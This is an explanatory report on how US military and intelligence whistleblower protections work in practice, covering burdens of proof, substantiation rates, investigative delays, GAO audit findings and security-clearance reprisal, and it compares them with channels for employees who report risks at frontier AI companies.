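# Do Formal Reporting Channels Protect People Who Report AI Risks? The Record of Military and Intelligence Whistleblower Laws

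## What is a formal reporting channel, and what would count as protection?

A whistleblower, or reporter, is a person who raises a concern about wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation where it arises. The legal meaning is narrower. Fine (2020), then head of the US Department of Defense's inspector general's office, told Congress in *Protecting Those Who Blow the Whistle on Government Wrongdoing* that a whistleblower is someone who reports, in good faith and to an authorised recipient, a breach of law or regulation, gross waste or mismanagement, misuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

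A formal reporting channel is a route that an organisation or a law has set up for raising concerns, with a named recipient and a procedure. It may be a hotline, a compliance office, a board committee or a regulator. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, ask employees with safety concerns to use such channels, but theirs have a short history. Channels in the US military and intelligence agencies have a much longer history, with statutes against retaliation, written procedures and official counts of complaints.

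The central office in the government system is the inspector general, an office inside an agency that investigates misconduct and should be independent of the agency's management. The Defense Department's inspector general runs a hotline that, according to Fine, receives about 14,000 contacts a year and opens about 6,000 cases. Callers can let the hotline share their name with those who need it, give a name but forbid the hotline to pass it on, or stay anonymous. Anonymous reports are far from useless: they accounted for 46% of the hotline referrals that led to substantiated findings in fiscal year 2019. (A substantiated allegation is one that the investigating office has found true under the standard of proof it applies.)

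The confidentiality of a whistleblower's name is limited. Federal law forbids an inspector general to disclose the name without the whistleblower's consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable in the investigation. DeVine (2024) points out in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* that this rule binds only the inspector general, so it does not stop a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name from revealing it. In a small team of specialists, colleagues may also guess who wrote a report from its contents.

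### What the law shields

A protected disclosure is a report that qualifies for legal protection because of its content, its recipient, or both. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses the term "protected communication", requires both. The report must concern a kind of wrongdoing or danger listed in the statute, and it must go to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a law-enforcement or investigative body, someone in the chain of command, a court-martial or another designated recipient.

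People can be protected even if what they report turns out to be wrong. Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026), a guide by an advocacy group that represents whistleblowers, explains that a reasonable belief is enough, meaning that an outsider with the same facts could have reached the same conclusion. Motive does not matter either, so an angry or self-interested soldier keeps the protection. But protection does depend on who receives the report. An intelligence officer who gives classified material to a newspaper falls outside the statutes, however serious the wrongdoing. DeVine notes that the statutes also exclude personal grievances and policy disputes.

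Reprisal is harm done to a reporter because of a protected disclosure. In the military it covers a bad evaluation, a reassignment, a lost promotion, a referral for a mental health evaluation, or an investigation opened to retaliate. Threats and withheld benefits also count. The military statute treats restriction, which means preventing or discouraging a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general, as a separate offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (2020) gives the example of a commander who learns that a subordinate plans to report him. He commits restriction if he stops her and reprisal if he punishes her after she reports.

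### From disclosure to remedy

Government Accountability Project describes a hypothetical staff sergeant who tells an inspector general that her commanding officer has falsified readiness reports. Two weeks later, her evaluation includes a kind of negative remark that none of her earlier evaluations had. The commander says the remark reflects real concerns about her work.

She now has two separate matters, the readiness reports and the remark, and they can end differently. For the remark, she must file a reprisal complaint, normally within a year. An inspector general's office then screens the complaint, officially within 60 days, by assuming her account is true and asking four questions. Did she make a protected disclosure, or did someone think she had? Did something adverse happen to her? Did the person responsible know of the disclosure? Could the disclosure plausibly have led to the adverse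 action? If the complaint leaves any of these unanswered, the office can close the case without a full investigation. A vague complaint that never names who received the disclosure may not get past this screening.

In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing inspectors general to assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days and to investigate only on "credible evidence". The Government Accountability Project expects inspectors general to close more undocumented complaints at intake as a result, but stresses that a memorandum cannot remove rights that a statute grants.

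Some cases are settled through mediation instead of the usual process. Fine's office began offering mediation in late 2017, and by January 2020, 114 complainants had used it to reach settlements with their employers. The terms included money, clean personnel records and neutral references.

If the sergeant's case passes screening and does not settle, investigators collect her personnel file, take sworn interviews and usually question the commander last. The investigators must come from outside both her chain of command and the commander's. The law gives them 180 days, a deadline they often miss. If they miss it, they must notify her of the delay and estimate when they will finish.

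If the inspector general finds in her favour, the civilian secretary of her service must then act on the report, and generally has 30 days to decide on correction or discipline. The remedy might be to strike the evaluation from her file or put her before a special promotion board. In many cases she must also apply to a board for the correction of military records, and if no final decision comes within 180 days, the law treats her application as denied. She can also apply to the board if the inspector general finds against her, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a federal court may eventually review the outcome. Civilian federal employees have a more direct route through the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that can itself order corrective action and discipline the people who retaliated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection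 Act (WPA)*.

### How much proof, and from whom

Most disputes are about causation. The sergeant can usually show that she reported something and that something bad happened to her afterward. It is harder to show that the report was the reason, and her superiors hold most of the evidence on that.

The ordinary civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) describes as proof that produces "a firm belief" in whoever decides the facts. Lawyers sometimes put this at 70 to 80% certainty, though no regulation sets a number.

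Under the contributing-factor test, the reporter need show only that the disclosure played some part in the harm, and the employer must then prove that it would have acted anyway. For civilian federal employees, it can be enough to show that the official responsible knew of the disclosure and acted soon after it. The agency must then prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Burden and degree of proof*. Military investigators apply the preponderance standard to both steps. DeVine reports that an intelligence agency also escapes liability if it shows by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

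Suppose the investigator accepts that the sergeant's disclosure had some influence, but thinks it 60% likely that the commander would have written the same remark anyway. She loses under the military rule, because 60% is more likely than not, but wins under the civilian rule, because 60% falls well short of a firm belief. At 40% she would win under both rules, and at 95% she would lose under both. The choice of rule therefore determines the outcome in the middle cases, where a manager has both a plausible reason and a grudge.

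The lighter burden also exists in private employment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. It held that a reporter does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, reasoning that such a requirement would be incompatible with shifting the burden to the employer.

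### Four meanings of "protection"

People who say that a channel protects reporters may mean prevention, detection or repair. Prevention means that managers do not retaliate because they expect to be punished. Military law sets a severe penalty for retaliation, up to three years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge, but a penalty deters managers only if they think someone will detect the offence. Detection means screening and investigating complaints, which an office can do badly even if the statute looks strong. Repair means undoing the harm to the reporter. The sergeant, for example, may win her finding and still have missed the promotion for which the evaluation disqualified her.

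A channel can also be judged by whether it acts on the original concern, which is often why the reporter spoke. Fine describes a whistleblower's complaint about Glenn Defense Marine Asia, a contractor that had overbilled the US Navy by tens of millions of dollars and bribed officers. The complaint led to guilty pleas from 17 former Navy and Defense Department officials, among others. The channel acted on the concern, but that doesn't show how the Navy treated the whistleblower. In principle, an inspector general can also uphold a reprisal claim while the danger that prompted the report continues, though military inspectors general must at least check that someone is investigating the underlying allegation.

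Congress has separated these purposes. Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees a procedure for bringing an "urgent concern" to Congress but, DeVine writes, no specific protection against reprisal. A presidential directive added specific protections in 2012.

### Two ways to count the same cases

Official statistics mostly measure how often reprisal is detected, and the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose that 1,000 people complain of reprisal in a year. The inspector general's office closes 900 complaints at screening, fully investigates the other 100 and substantiates 10. The rate per complaint, which is substantiated cases divided by all complaints closed, is 1%. The rate per investigation, which is substantiated cases divided by full investigations completed, is 10%. Both figures are correct, so the office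 and its critics can accurately cite very different rates.

The rates can also move in opposite directions. If the office screens complaints more strictly the following year, investigating only 50 of 1,000 and upholding 8, the rate per investigation rises to 16%, but two fewer people win and the rate per complaint falls to 0.8%. Mediation also complicates the count, because a complainant who settles for back pay gets something but isn't counted among the upheld complaints.

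The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Defense Department substantiated about 2.4% of the military reprisal allegations it closed in fiscal years 2017 to 2019, which is close to a rate per complaint. The Government Accountability Project compares military rates of 2 to 4% with 10 to 30% for civil servants and attributes much of the gap to the burden of proof. The burden surely matters, but part of the gap may come from different denominators, because the civil-service range comes from a study of litigation, and people who litigate have already passed some filters that a hotline complainant has not.

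### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The most obvious likeness between intelligence officers and AI engineers is secrecy. Intelligence officers have to keep their reports within channels that protect classified information, and AI engineers work under a commercial version of that constraint. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law gives employees immunity for revealing a trade secret if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In both settings, going public is risky, which makes the internal channel more important. DeVine records the official reasoning that employees who trust the channel are more likely to use it, while those who don't may stay silent or leak. An AI company that wants to keep its secrets has the same reason to want a channel its staff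 trust.

The second difficulty is that these reports can depend on technical judgement. Competent people can disagree about whether a maintenance shortcut endangers an aircrew, or whether a test result means that a model could help someone build a weapon. Whoever receives the report may have to rely on the accused managers' own experts for an answer. Disagreement also makes reprisal easier to excuse, because a manager can present a bad performance review as an honest opinion of the reporter's competence.

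Loyalty and the fear of losing access can also discourage reporting, though less visibly. Government Accountability Project concedes that speaking up in uniform can feel disloyal, and employees who believe strongly in their company's mission may feel the same way. An intelligence agency can end someone's career without formally dismissing them by revoking their security clearance. Most jobs at AI companies don't require a clearance, but a company can take a researcher off a project or remove their access to a model. The researcher may then be unable to tell whether anyone fixed the problem.

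The likeness is weaker in the employment relationship. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid, and LawAI notes that no general federal statute forbids dismissing them for whistleblowing. They are protected only where a state law, a court doctrine or an industry-specific statute protects them. But unlike a soldier, an engineer can resign and join a competitor the next month.

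AI companies can use pay to keep employees silent in a way the government cannot. Much of an employee's wealth may consist of equity in the company, and in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. A service member also has a lot to lose in a pension, but a commander cannot make it conditional on lifelong silence about the Army.

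A soldier may report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if no one has broken a rule, but California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most employees of frontier AI companies, protects only reports of legal violations. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests have shown that users can get extremely effective help with bioweapons with a little effort to bypass the safeguards. An employee who took those results to the government would have no protection under that statute unless the release broke a law. California has since enacted SB 53, which covers some catastrophic risks from frontier models.

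## How often are military reprisal complaints upheld, and what follows?

Congress passed the Military Whistleblower Protection Act in 1988. The act, since much amended, is now section 1034 of title 10 of the United States Code and applies to members of the armed forces. Other statutes cover the Defense Department's civilian employees and its contractors' staff. Much of the public evidence on how the act works comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and is unrelated to the Government Accountability Project. GAO's analysts have read the inspectors general's case files as well as their published totals.

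### What the act covers

According to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2015), any lawful communication to a member of Congress or an inspector general is protected, whatever its subject. A communication can be unlawful if it passes classified or private information to someone with no right to receive it, or if it contains a threat. A report to the chain of command or the military police is protected only if the service member reasonably believes that the information shows one of the wrongs listed in the statute, which include threats by a colleague to kill or seriously injure people or to damage property.

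GAO drew a random sample of 124 case files to represent the 498 military reprisal cases that the department's inspector general closed in fiscal year 2013. In about 62% of cases the service member had reported to the chain of command, in 53% to an inspector general and in 18% to Congress, with some reporting to more than one. Officials told GAO that covering reports to the chain of command greatly widens the act's reach, because telling a superior about a problem is ordinary military procedure. About half the cases involved a reported breach of law or regulation and 39% an abuse of authority. Only 11% involved a danger to public health or safety, the category closest to what an AI engineer might report.

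In restriction cases, investigators ask whether the superior's words or conduct would have stopped a reasonable person from contacting Congress or an inspector general. The Defense Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes two violations in Hawaii. At Special Operations Command Pacific, an Air Force colonel was so dismissive of an Army major's concerns that a reasonable service member would have stopped writing to Congress, given the colonel's rank. At Pearl Harbor, a Navy captain gave a lieutenant commander a letter of instruction that forbade communication with "other entities" on certain matters. The letter made no exception for Congress or an inspector general, which was enough for a violation. A company's nondisclosure agreement with no exception for regulators would have the same flaw.

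Until December 2013, a service member had 60 days from learning of a personnel action to complain that it was reprisal. Congress then extended the period to a year, and investigators may accept a later complaint if there is a compelling reason for the delay.

A military reprisal complaint can go to the inspector general of the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps, or to the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office oversees the other four. In the fiscal 2013 cases, about 70% of complainants had filed with a service inspector general, 23% with the department's hotline and 6% through a member of Congress. The department's office can investigate a complaint itself or send it to a service. Either way, no outcome, including a decision not to investigate, is final until the office approves it. Most of its work on military cases is therefore reviewing what the services have done.

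### The four questions in practice

Investigators used to call their four questions the "acid test", according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2012). A full investigation must answer all four based on the evidence.

Even a serious complaint can fail if the service member's disclosure does not count as a protected communication, though only about 4% of the cases closed in fiscal 2013 failed on that point. *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side With Military Whistleblowers*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, describes the case of Lt. Col. Mike Holmes, an Army reservist who raised concerns about a proposed information operation. Holmes followed directions to discuss them with an Army lawyer, and later complained that the Army had opened an investigation of him in retaliation. The Defense Department's inspector general dismissed the complaint in 2010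 because it did not regard the lawyer as an authorised recipient. Holmes said that nobody from the office had phoned him. After *Rolling Stone* published the details and his lawyer asked for another look, the office opened a full investigation.

Investigators next look for an unfavourable personnel action. The department's rules define a personnel action as anything that affects or could affect a service member's current position or career. In the fiscal 2013 files, 44% of cases involved a poor evaluation, 39% disciplinary action and 27% an unwelcome assignment. An evaluation signed before the service member made the report cannot be a reprisal for it. About 9% of cases failed because investigators found no relevant personnel action.

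Then investigators ask whether the official responsible knew of the report. Suspicion is enough, so a commander who wrongly believes that a sergeant has written to Congress can still commit reprisal. Only about 3% of cases failed at this stage, but a reporter whose name stayed secret may struggle to show that the commander knew or suspected anything.

Far more cases fail on the last question, whether the official would have taken the same action anyway, than on the other three. Investigators are supposed to weigh the official's stated reasons and motive, the time between the report and the action, and the treatment of comparable people who had reported nothing. About 37% of the fiscal 2013 cases closed because investigators concluded that the official would have acted the same way regardless. These were roughly seven in ten of the cases that failed on any of the four questions. Other cases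 ended for different reasons, such as the complainant filing too late, withdrawing or ceasing to respond.

### The rates and their denominators

The Defense Department's inspector general calculates its substantiation rate from full investigations only, while its critics usually count every complaint. The table below gives the denominator for each figure. The most recent figures come from DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which uses the department's current name, the Department of War.

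| Period | What the rate counts | Substantiated | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years to 2008 | Nearly 3,000 reprisal cases | Not given | Under 10% | Associated Press, cited by POGO |
| Fiscal 2011 | Complaints handled, including those dismissed after a preliminary inquiry | 27 | Under 10% | POGO |
| Fiscal 2013 | All military cases closed by the department's and services' inspectors general | 21 | 4% | GAO, 2015 |
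| Fiscal 2013 | Preliminary inquiries and full investigations by the services | 18 | 6% | GAO, 2015 |
| Fiscal 2013 | Full investigations by the department's inspector general (16) | 3 | 19% | GAO, 2015 |
| Fiscal 2014 | All military cases closed by the department's and services' inspectors general | 23 | 4% | GAO, 2015 |
| Fiscal 2014 | Preliminary inquiries and full investigations by the services | 21 | 6% | GAO, 2015 |
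| Fiscal 2014 | Full investigations by the department's inspector general (23) | 2 | 9% | GAO, 2015 |
| Fiscal 2017 to 2019 | Military reprisal allegations closed by the department | Not given | About 2.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| April to September 2025 | Reprisal investigations closed by the department's own unit (9), contractors and civilians included | 1 | 11% | DoD OIG |
| April to September 2025 | Restriction investigations closed by the same unit (4) | 2 | 50% | DoD OIG |
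| October 2025 to March 2026 | Investigations of senior-official misconduct, reprisal and restriction combined (15) | No separate figure | None | DoW OIG |

The fiscal 2011 total of 27 consists of 10 substantiated cases from the first half of the year and 17 from the second. Service members submitted 436 complaints that year, up from 357 in fiscal 2006. The substantiated cases equal about 6% of the year's complaints, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because many of the cases that closed in 2011 had begun earlier. POGO also found that the office had dismissed around 70% of complaints after only a preliminary inquiry, without sending out investigators. A spokesman told POGO that the office had never analysed why most complaints failed.

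Even the 4% for fiscal 2013 and 2014 probably overstates a service member's chances, because the denominator leaves out some complaints. Officials from the two services that handled about 80% of the services' reprisal investigations told GAO they didn't track or report complaints they dropped at the outset for lack of a protected communication or a personnel action. The department's inspector general told GAO that the services should have submitted those complaints for review.

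The figures for the department's own full investigations are based on very few cases. One more substantiated case in fiscal 2013 would have raised the rate from 19% to 25%, so the fall to 9% the next year is weak evidence of a trend. For the services, GAO could not calculate a rate per full investigation. It estimated that about 43% of the fiscal 2013 cases that staff had recorded as fully investigated had ended at an earlier stage. The inspector general uses the same records for its reports to Congress, so GAO warned that the office may have misstated its investigative work.

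The department's unit substantiated one reprisal case between April and September 2025, and it concerned a contractor. Honeywell had told a subcontractor to remove a security guard from its Minneapolis site after the guard reported neglected security duties, falsified time records, illegal drug activity, and political and racist comments. The unit therefore upheld no reprisal complaints from service members in those six months. The services may still have upheld some, because they conduct most military investigations and the unit's figures exclude those.

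One complaint that the unit rejected came from a Navy captain who had made protected communications alleging that the Navy misrepresented the factors behind a SEAL candidate's death and put false information about its cause in a press release. The captain alleged that a rear admiral responded by starting disciplinary proceedings and requiring the captain to show cause for remaining in the Navy. Five of the unit's ten unsubstantiated reprisal and restriction investigations involved a senior official, meaning a colonel, a Navy captain or someone of higher rank, or a civilian of similar standing.

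Restriction complaints were upheld more often, in two of four cases. The sample is tiny, but there is a plausible reason for a difference. An investigator can read a letter of instruction and judge its likely effect without deciding what the captain would have done in other circumstances. Reprisal cases require that kind of judgment, and the commander usually has an explanation ready.

The inspector general reported a combined total of 15 completed investigations for October 2025 to March 2026, compared with 16 in the previous six months. The later period was the first full reporting period after Hegseth's memorandum on inspector-general procedure, but the combined total does not show whether reprisal complaints fared differently. A low rate of upheld complaints does not by itself prove that the system fails whistleblowers, since some complaints are weak.

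### How long reporters wait

GAO's 2012 review examined a random sample of 91 cases closed between January 2009 and March 2011. It estimated that 70% of cases missed the 180-day deadline and that the average case took 451 days, with a margin of error of 94 days.

The 61 sampled cases that were dismissed without a full investigation took no less time than the 28 that were fully investigated, averaging 469 days compared with 395. A few very slow cases raised the average for dismissals, including one that took 2,215 days, or about six years. Both groups are too small to represent all cases, but in many of the dismissed ones, the service member waited more than a year to learn that there would be no full investigation.

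Service members and the Secretary of Defense rarely received the required notices of delay. In the 64 sampled cases that ran past 180 days, GAO found evidence of a notice to the service member in two and to the Secretary in none. Officials said they had stopped notifying the Secretary's office because staff there did not know what to do with the information. The inspector general resumed the notices in October 2011, during GAO's review.

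Three years later, the delays were no shorter. In fiscal 2013 and 2014, investigations that passed the screening stage took 526 days on average. The Army was the slowest service, averaging 618 days, and its longest case took 2,353 days. In September 2014, 822 military reprisal cases were open, including three filed in fiscal 2008.

Notices had become more common, but GAO estimated that about 47% of the files that needed one still had no evidence of one. When the office did send a notice, it typically did so about 353 days after the complaint, nearly six months late. It typically estimated in the notice that the case would take another 78 days, and cases typically took 57 days longer than estimated. Service officials said they generally used a standard estimate because they could not predict how long the many layers of review would take.

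A wait of 526 days spans at least one annual promotion round. Officials told GAO that commanders usually halt personnel actions during an active investigation, which may help someone facing discharge. But a service member generally gets no relief from an evaluation already on file until the inspector general has upheld the complaint. A 2011 internal review raised the concern that some complainants had withdrawn because the process took so long. Such withdrawals also lower the share of all complaints that are upheld.

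Officials blamed staff shortages and the number of cases. The department's inspector general expanded its reprisal staff from 17 in fiscal 2006 to 30 in fiscal 2011 and 53 by March 2015. All six field investigators GAO interviewed in the services said 180 days was not a reasonable limit for every case unless an investigator could work on only one reprisal complaint.

Delays continued despite more staff. According to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019), about 85% of the department's own investigations of reprisal and senior-official misconduct exceeded their time limits in fiscal 2018. The services were supposed to notify the department's inspector general of a new reprisal complaint within 10 days, but took an average of 17 to 84 days, depending on the service. The investigating offices generally met their own quality goals for investigations that year.

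### What was missing from the case files

GAO's most serious findings concern how investigators reached their conclusions. In fiscal 2013, the services closed about 70% of cases after a "preliminary inquiry", a stage between screening and a full investigation that the department's guidance did not provide for. In these inquiries, investigators often did more than the department required at screening, such as interviewing witnesses. But they also rejected complaints on grounds that, under the guidance, only a full investigation could establish.

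In about 38% of preliminary inquiries, the service decided that the official would have taken the same action without the report. The guidance requires an interview with the official first, because the answer depends on the official's reasons and motive. GAO found no evidence of such an interview in these files. Investigators had relied instead on the service member's performance history, which is a weak basis when the complaint is about a bad evaluation, because the history may include that evaluation.

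About 59% of preliminary inquiry files and 10% of full investigation files also lacked evidence that investigators had interviewed the complainant, although the guidance requires that interview in every case. GAO checked each file for up to 13 items, including an investigation plan, a legal review and evidence supporting the outcome, and counted only those the case required. At least 79% of preliminary inquiry files and at least 23% of full investigation files lacked one or more required items.

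GAO's evidence shows that the department often approved the rejection of complaints without a record that would let a reviewer tell whether the rejection was sound. It cannot show how many genuine victims of reprisal lost, because GAO deliberately did not reconsider whether any complaint deserved to succeed. An incomplete file also does not prove that a decision was wrong, since an investigator may have held an interview and failed to record it.

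### How the department checked the services

The department's inspector general is supposed to catch such problems before it approves a case. In 2011 it set up a team to review the services' investigations full time. Reviewers filled out a worksheet on each case that covered, for example, whether the investigator had interviewed the right people and came from outside the immediate chain of command.

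GAO estimated that the review team returned only about 8% of the service cases closed in fiscal 2013 for more work. In two of the 89 service cases in GAO's sample, the department rejected the service's conclusion and took over the investigation. Yet in about 45% of service investigations, the review worksheet did not fully describe the case's deficiencies. When reviewers did note a problem, they typically wrote that it had not affected the outcome, and they did not always explain why.

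Some of the problems concerned the investigator's independence. In one interview, an investigator told the service member that nothing in the military is unbiased because there is a chain of command. The service's headquarters said the investigators in that case seemed unfair, but the department's reviewer recorded no evidence of bias. In another case, the reviewer noted that the investigator had not come from outside the chain of command, as the law requires, but wrote that this had made no difference. The department approved both cases.

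Only about 43% of the files reviewers examined contained a transcript of the interview with the complainant, and 26% had one for the official accused of reprisal. The department accepted summaries instead, although its reviewers said they could judge an interviewer's impartiality only from a transcript. The department's case system also had no record of at least 22% of the services' investigations, so the department might not learn of a complaint until a service sent in the finished report.

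Field investigators heard little about the quality of their work. The department had stopped sending its worksheets to the services in 2012, and three of the six field investigators GAO interviewed had never received feedback from the department on a reprisal case. Service officials took the lack of questions as a sign that their investigations met expectations, while the department's reviewers were telling GAO that the quality could be better. Military investigators in the Army and Air Force typically left after three years, so many handled only a few reprisal cases.

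The department's inspector general accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations in 2015 but objected that the review gave too little credit for its progress since 2012. The inspector general promised to resume sending worksheets and to require investigators to confirm in writing that they were outside the chain of command. GAO also wanted investigators to attest to their independence, because it had seen signs of bias in some who were outside the chain of command. By November 2018, the department had carried out 18 of the 25 recommendations GAO had made in three reviews of its reprisal programme since 2012, but it had still not fully standardised the stages of an investigation across the services.

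### Who could see a reporter's name

A reporter's confidentiality depends on the office's computer systems as well as its staff's discretion. GAO's 2019 review found that, between 2016 and 2018, employees in all the inspector-general offices could open sensitive whistleblower information they had no need to see. The Air Force's system let users from other parts of the department read case descriptions and complainants' names. Army and Navy inspector-general staff could view allegations and investigations involving colleagues in their own offices. Marine Corps offices could see other offices' cases.

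These findings about access do not establish that anyone misused it or leaked a name. They matter most to a person reporting misconduct inside an inspector general's office, because that person's colleagues run the system that holds the complaint. The department's guidance on such internal complaints also did not tell investigators to avoid identifying the complainant when they interviewed the person under investigation. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps guidance did not specify when an investigator could disclose a complainant's name without consent.

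In a 2014 government survey, 18% of Defense Department employees did not feel they could report a suspected breach of the law without fear of reprisal. The figure was a quarter among employees of the department's inspector general, the office that investigates reprisal.

### After a finding

An inspector general who upholds a complaint cannot remove the bad evaluation or restore the lost promotion. When GAO reviewed the process in 2012, that was up to the boards for the correction of military records. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have one, and the Navy's also hears cases from marines. A favourable finding gave the applicant strong evidence but did not settle the application, so after a long wait for the inspector general's decision, the applicant still had to persuade the board.

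GAO found that neither the department's inspector general nor the boards consistently tracked what successful complainants received. The department therefore could not reliably tell how often people found to have suffered reprisal had their careers restored. Its data on discipline for the people who had retaliated were also unreliable. By 2015, officials said a new case system let them follow up on the corrective action the services took in substantiated cases.

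Service members have no right under the act to sue the commander or the service for reprisal. They can ask a court to review the board's decision on their records, but the judge examines how officials handled the claim and does not retry it. The employee in *Murray v. UBS*, who sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, could take his case to a jury. Because service members lack that option, they depend more on the quality of the inspector general's investigation.

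The inspector general cannot impose discipline either. The office can recommend action, but the service or agency responsible for the offender decides. DoD OIG's 2025 report gives the status of six substantiated cases, three of them new and three from earlier periods. Five had not yet received a final response. These included both Hawaii restriction cases and the Honeywell case, which the Air Force was reviewing. Another contractor case, against L.C. Industries in Mississippi, was pending litigation. Officials were still considering how to respond to a reprisal finding at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts. Because the report leaves out cases resolved in earlier periods, it cannot be used to calculate a general rate of discipline.

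In the sixth case, the inspector general found unlawful restriction in a military intelligence company of the Georgia Army National Guard at Fort Gillem. In September 2025, the Army reported that the general in charge of its Human Resources Command had decided to close the matter without action against the person responsible. The inspector general then closed its recommendation.

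## How often are intelligence-community reprisal complaints upheld, and what follows?

Civilian intelligence officers got a workable ban on reprisal much later than soldiers did. They work in the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and offices under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 does not cover them. Most of their protections date from 2012 or later. Less public information is available on how those protections work than on how the military ones do, partly because the agencies treat some of the numbers as sensitive.

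### From a presidential directive to statutes

In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community (the IC IG), alongside the inspectors general of the individual agencies. It also banned reprisal against people who complained to the new office but, as DeVine notes, set no standards for applying the ban. President Obama set some standards in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19).

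Part A of the directive forbids reprisal through personnel actions, including decisions about pay, promotions and evaluations, and orders to undergo psychiatric testing. Part B forbids reprisal through decisions about a person's access to classified information. Under both parts, the agency's own inspector general decides whether reprisal took place and may recommend a remedy, which the agency head must consider but can refuse. Part C lets someone whose complaint fails within the agency ask for a review by inspectors general from other agencies.

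The directive had gaps. A later president could revoke it. It protected reports to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the Director of National Intelligence, but not to Congress. Its ban on personnel reprisals also did not cover contractors. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents in 2013 while working at the National Security Agency (NSA) for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, said that official channels did not protect someone in his position.

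Congress has since written most of PPD-19 into title 50 of the United States Code. In 2014 it enacted section 3234, on personnel actions, and section 3341(j), on security clearances. Section 3234 protects reports to the congressional intelligence committees and their members, and it covers mismanagement, whereas PPD-19 covered only gross mismanagement. Congress extended protection to contractors in January 2018 and wrote the external review into law as section 3236 in December 2019. Section 3234 does not apply to the FBI, although section 3341(j) does. Service members posted to intelligence agencies rely on the military statute when they complain about a personnel action. The 1998 procedure for taking an "urgent concern" to Congress is separate from these protections.

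### Losing a clearance

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. Almost every job in an intelligence agency requires one, as do most of the contractor jobs a dismissed officer might move to. Someone who loses only their job can apply to another agency, but losing a clearance shuts a person out of all of them. That person may also be barred from describing much of their past work to an outside employer.

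POGO's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation* gives the example of Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee who had reported alleged wrongdoing through authorised channels. The FBI arrested him, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act before dropping those charges. He lost his clearance and found work in an Apple store.

A reporter can contest the loss of a clearance only within the executive branch. Section 3341(j) forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation and requires them to have an appeal procedure, but DeVine notes that the law permits no judicial review and gives the reporter no right to sue. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisal against other civil servants, has no authority over complaints from intelligence staff, and the Merit Systems Protection Board usually has none either. The agency's usual defence is that it would have revoked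 the clearance anyway. This may not be hard to prove, because a clearance decision is a judgement about whether someone can be trusted in future, and officials can nearly always point to something in a long career that counts against the person.

An employee may keep their government job during a clearance appeal but go without pay. The Washington Times (2019) reported in June that Adam Lovinger, a Pentagon analyst, had lost his appeal and was still suspended without pay. After a closed hearing, an administrative judge had found that he mishandled secrets. Lovinger had also filed a reprisal complaint against his former boss with the Defense Department's inspector general. By then, the department could cite an official finding of misconduct as an independent reason for revoking his clearance.

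Daily Muck's *Reports of Reprisal by Navy Official Substantiated* describes a substantiated case of reprisal at the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group in Fort Meade, Maryland. A Navy officer had reported that the commander gave an inaccurate account of mission readiness, and the commander then recommended revoking the officer's clearance. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated and found that the recommendation was reprisal.

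The link between report and reprisal was unusually direct because the officer had accused the same person who recommended the revocation. Having investigators from outside the Navy may also have helped. Officials told GAO that the Defense Department's inspector general chooses to investigate every allegation of clearance reprisal under PPD-19 that involves the department's personnel. But an inspector general cannot grant or restore a clearance. Although the finding established that the commander had broken the rules, other officials still had to decide whether the officer kept the clearance and whether the commander faced discipline.

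### The appeal, step by step

Suppose a CIA analyst reports a wasteful contract to the agency's inspector general and receives her first bad evaluation a month later. She must first file a reprisal complaint inside the CIA, and she cannot take it further until the agency has ruled. People whose cases stall can therefore be left with no way to proceed.

The Daily Beast's *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* describes the case of a CIA officer, known by the court pseudonym James Pars, who was left without a ruling to appeal. Pars had reported that his superior at a base in a war zone took staff on needless errands through areas that rockets often hit. He then received a critical performance review, and the CIA ended his one-year posting after four months. He filed a reprisal complaint in April 2015. Under PPD-19, a ruling is expected within 240 days, but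 Pars still had none after some 630 days. He sued instead, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PPD-19 cannot be the basis for a lawsuit. The suit was still pending in February 2018. Under PPD-19, whether Pars's account of his superior was fair would not have settled whether the CIA had retaliated.

If the CIA rules against the analyst, she can ask the IC IG for an external review panel. A CIA regulation gives her 60 days to do so, but the IC IG's guidance, as GAO described it in 2020, allowed 45 days from the written decision. Section 3236 sets no deadline. An analyst who relied on the CIA's figure could have missed the IC IG's deadline by two weeks.

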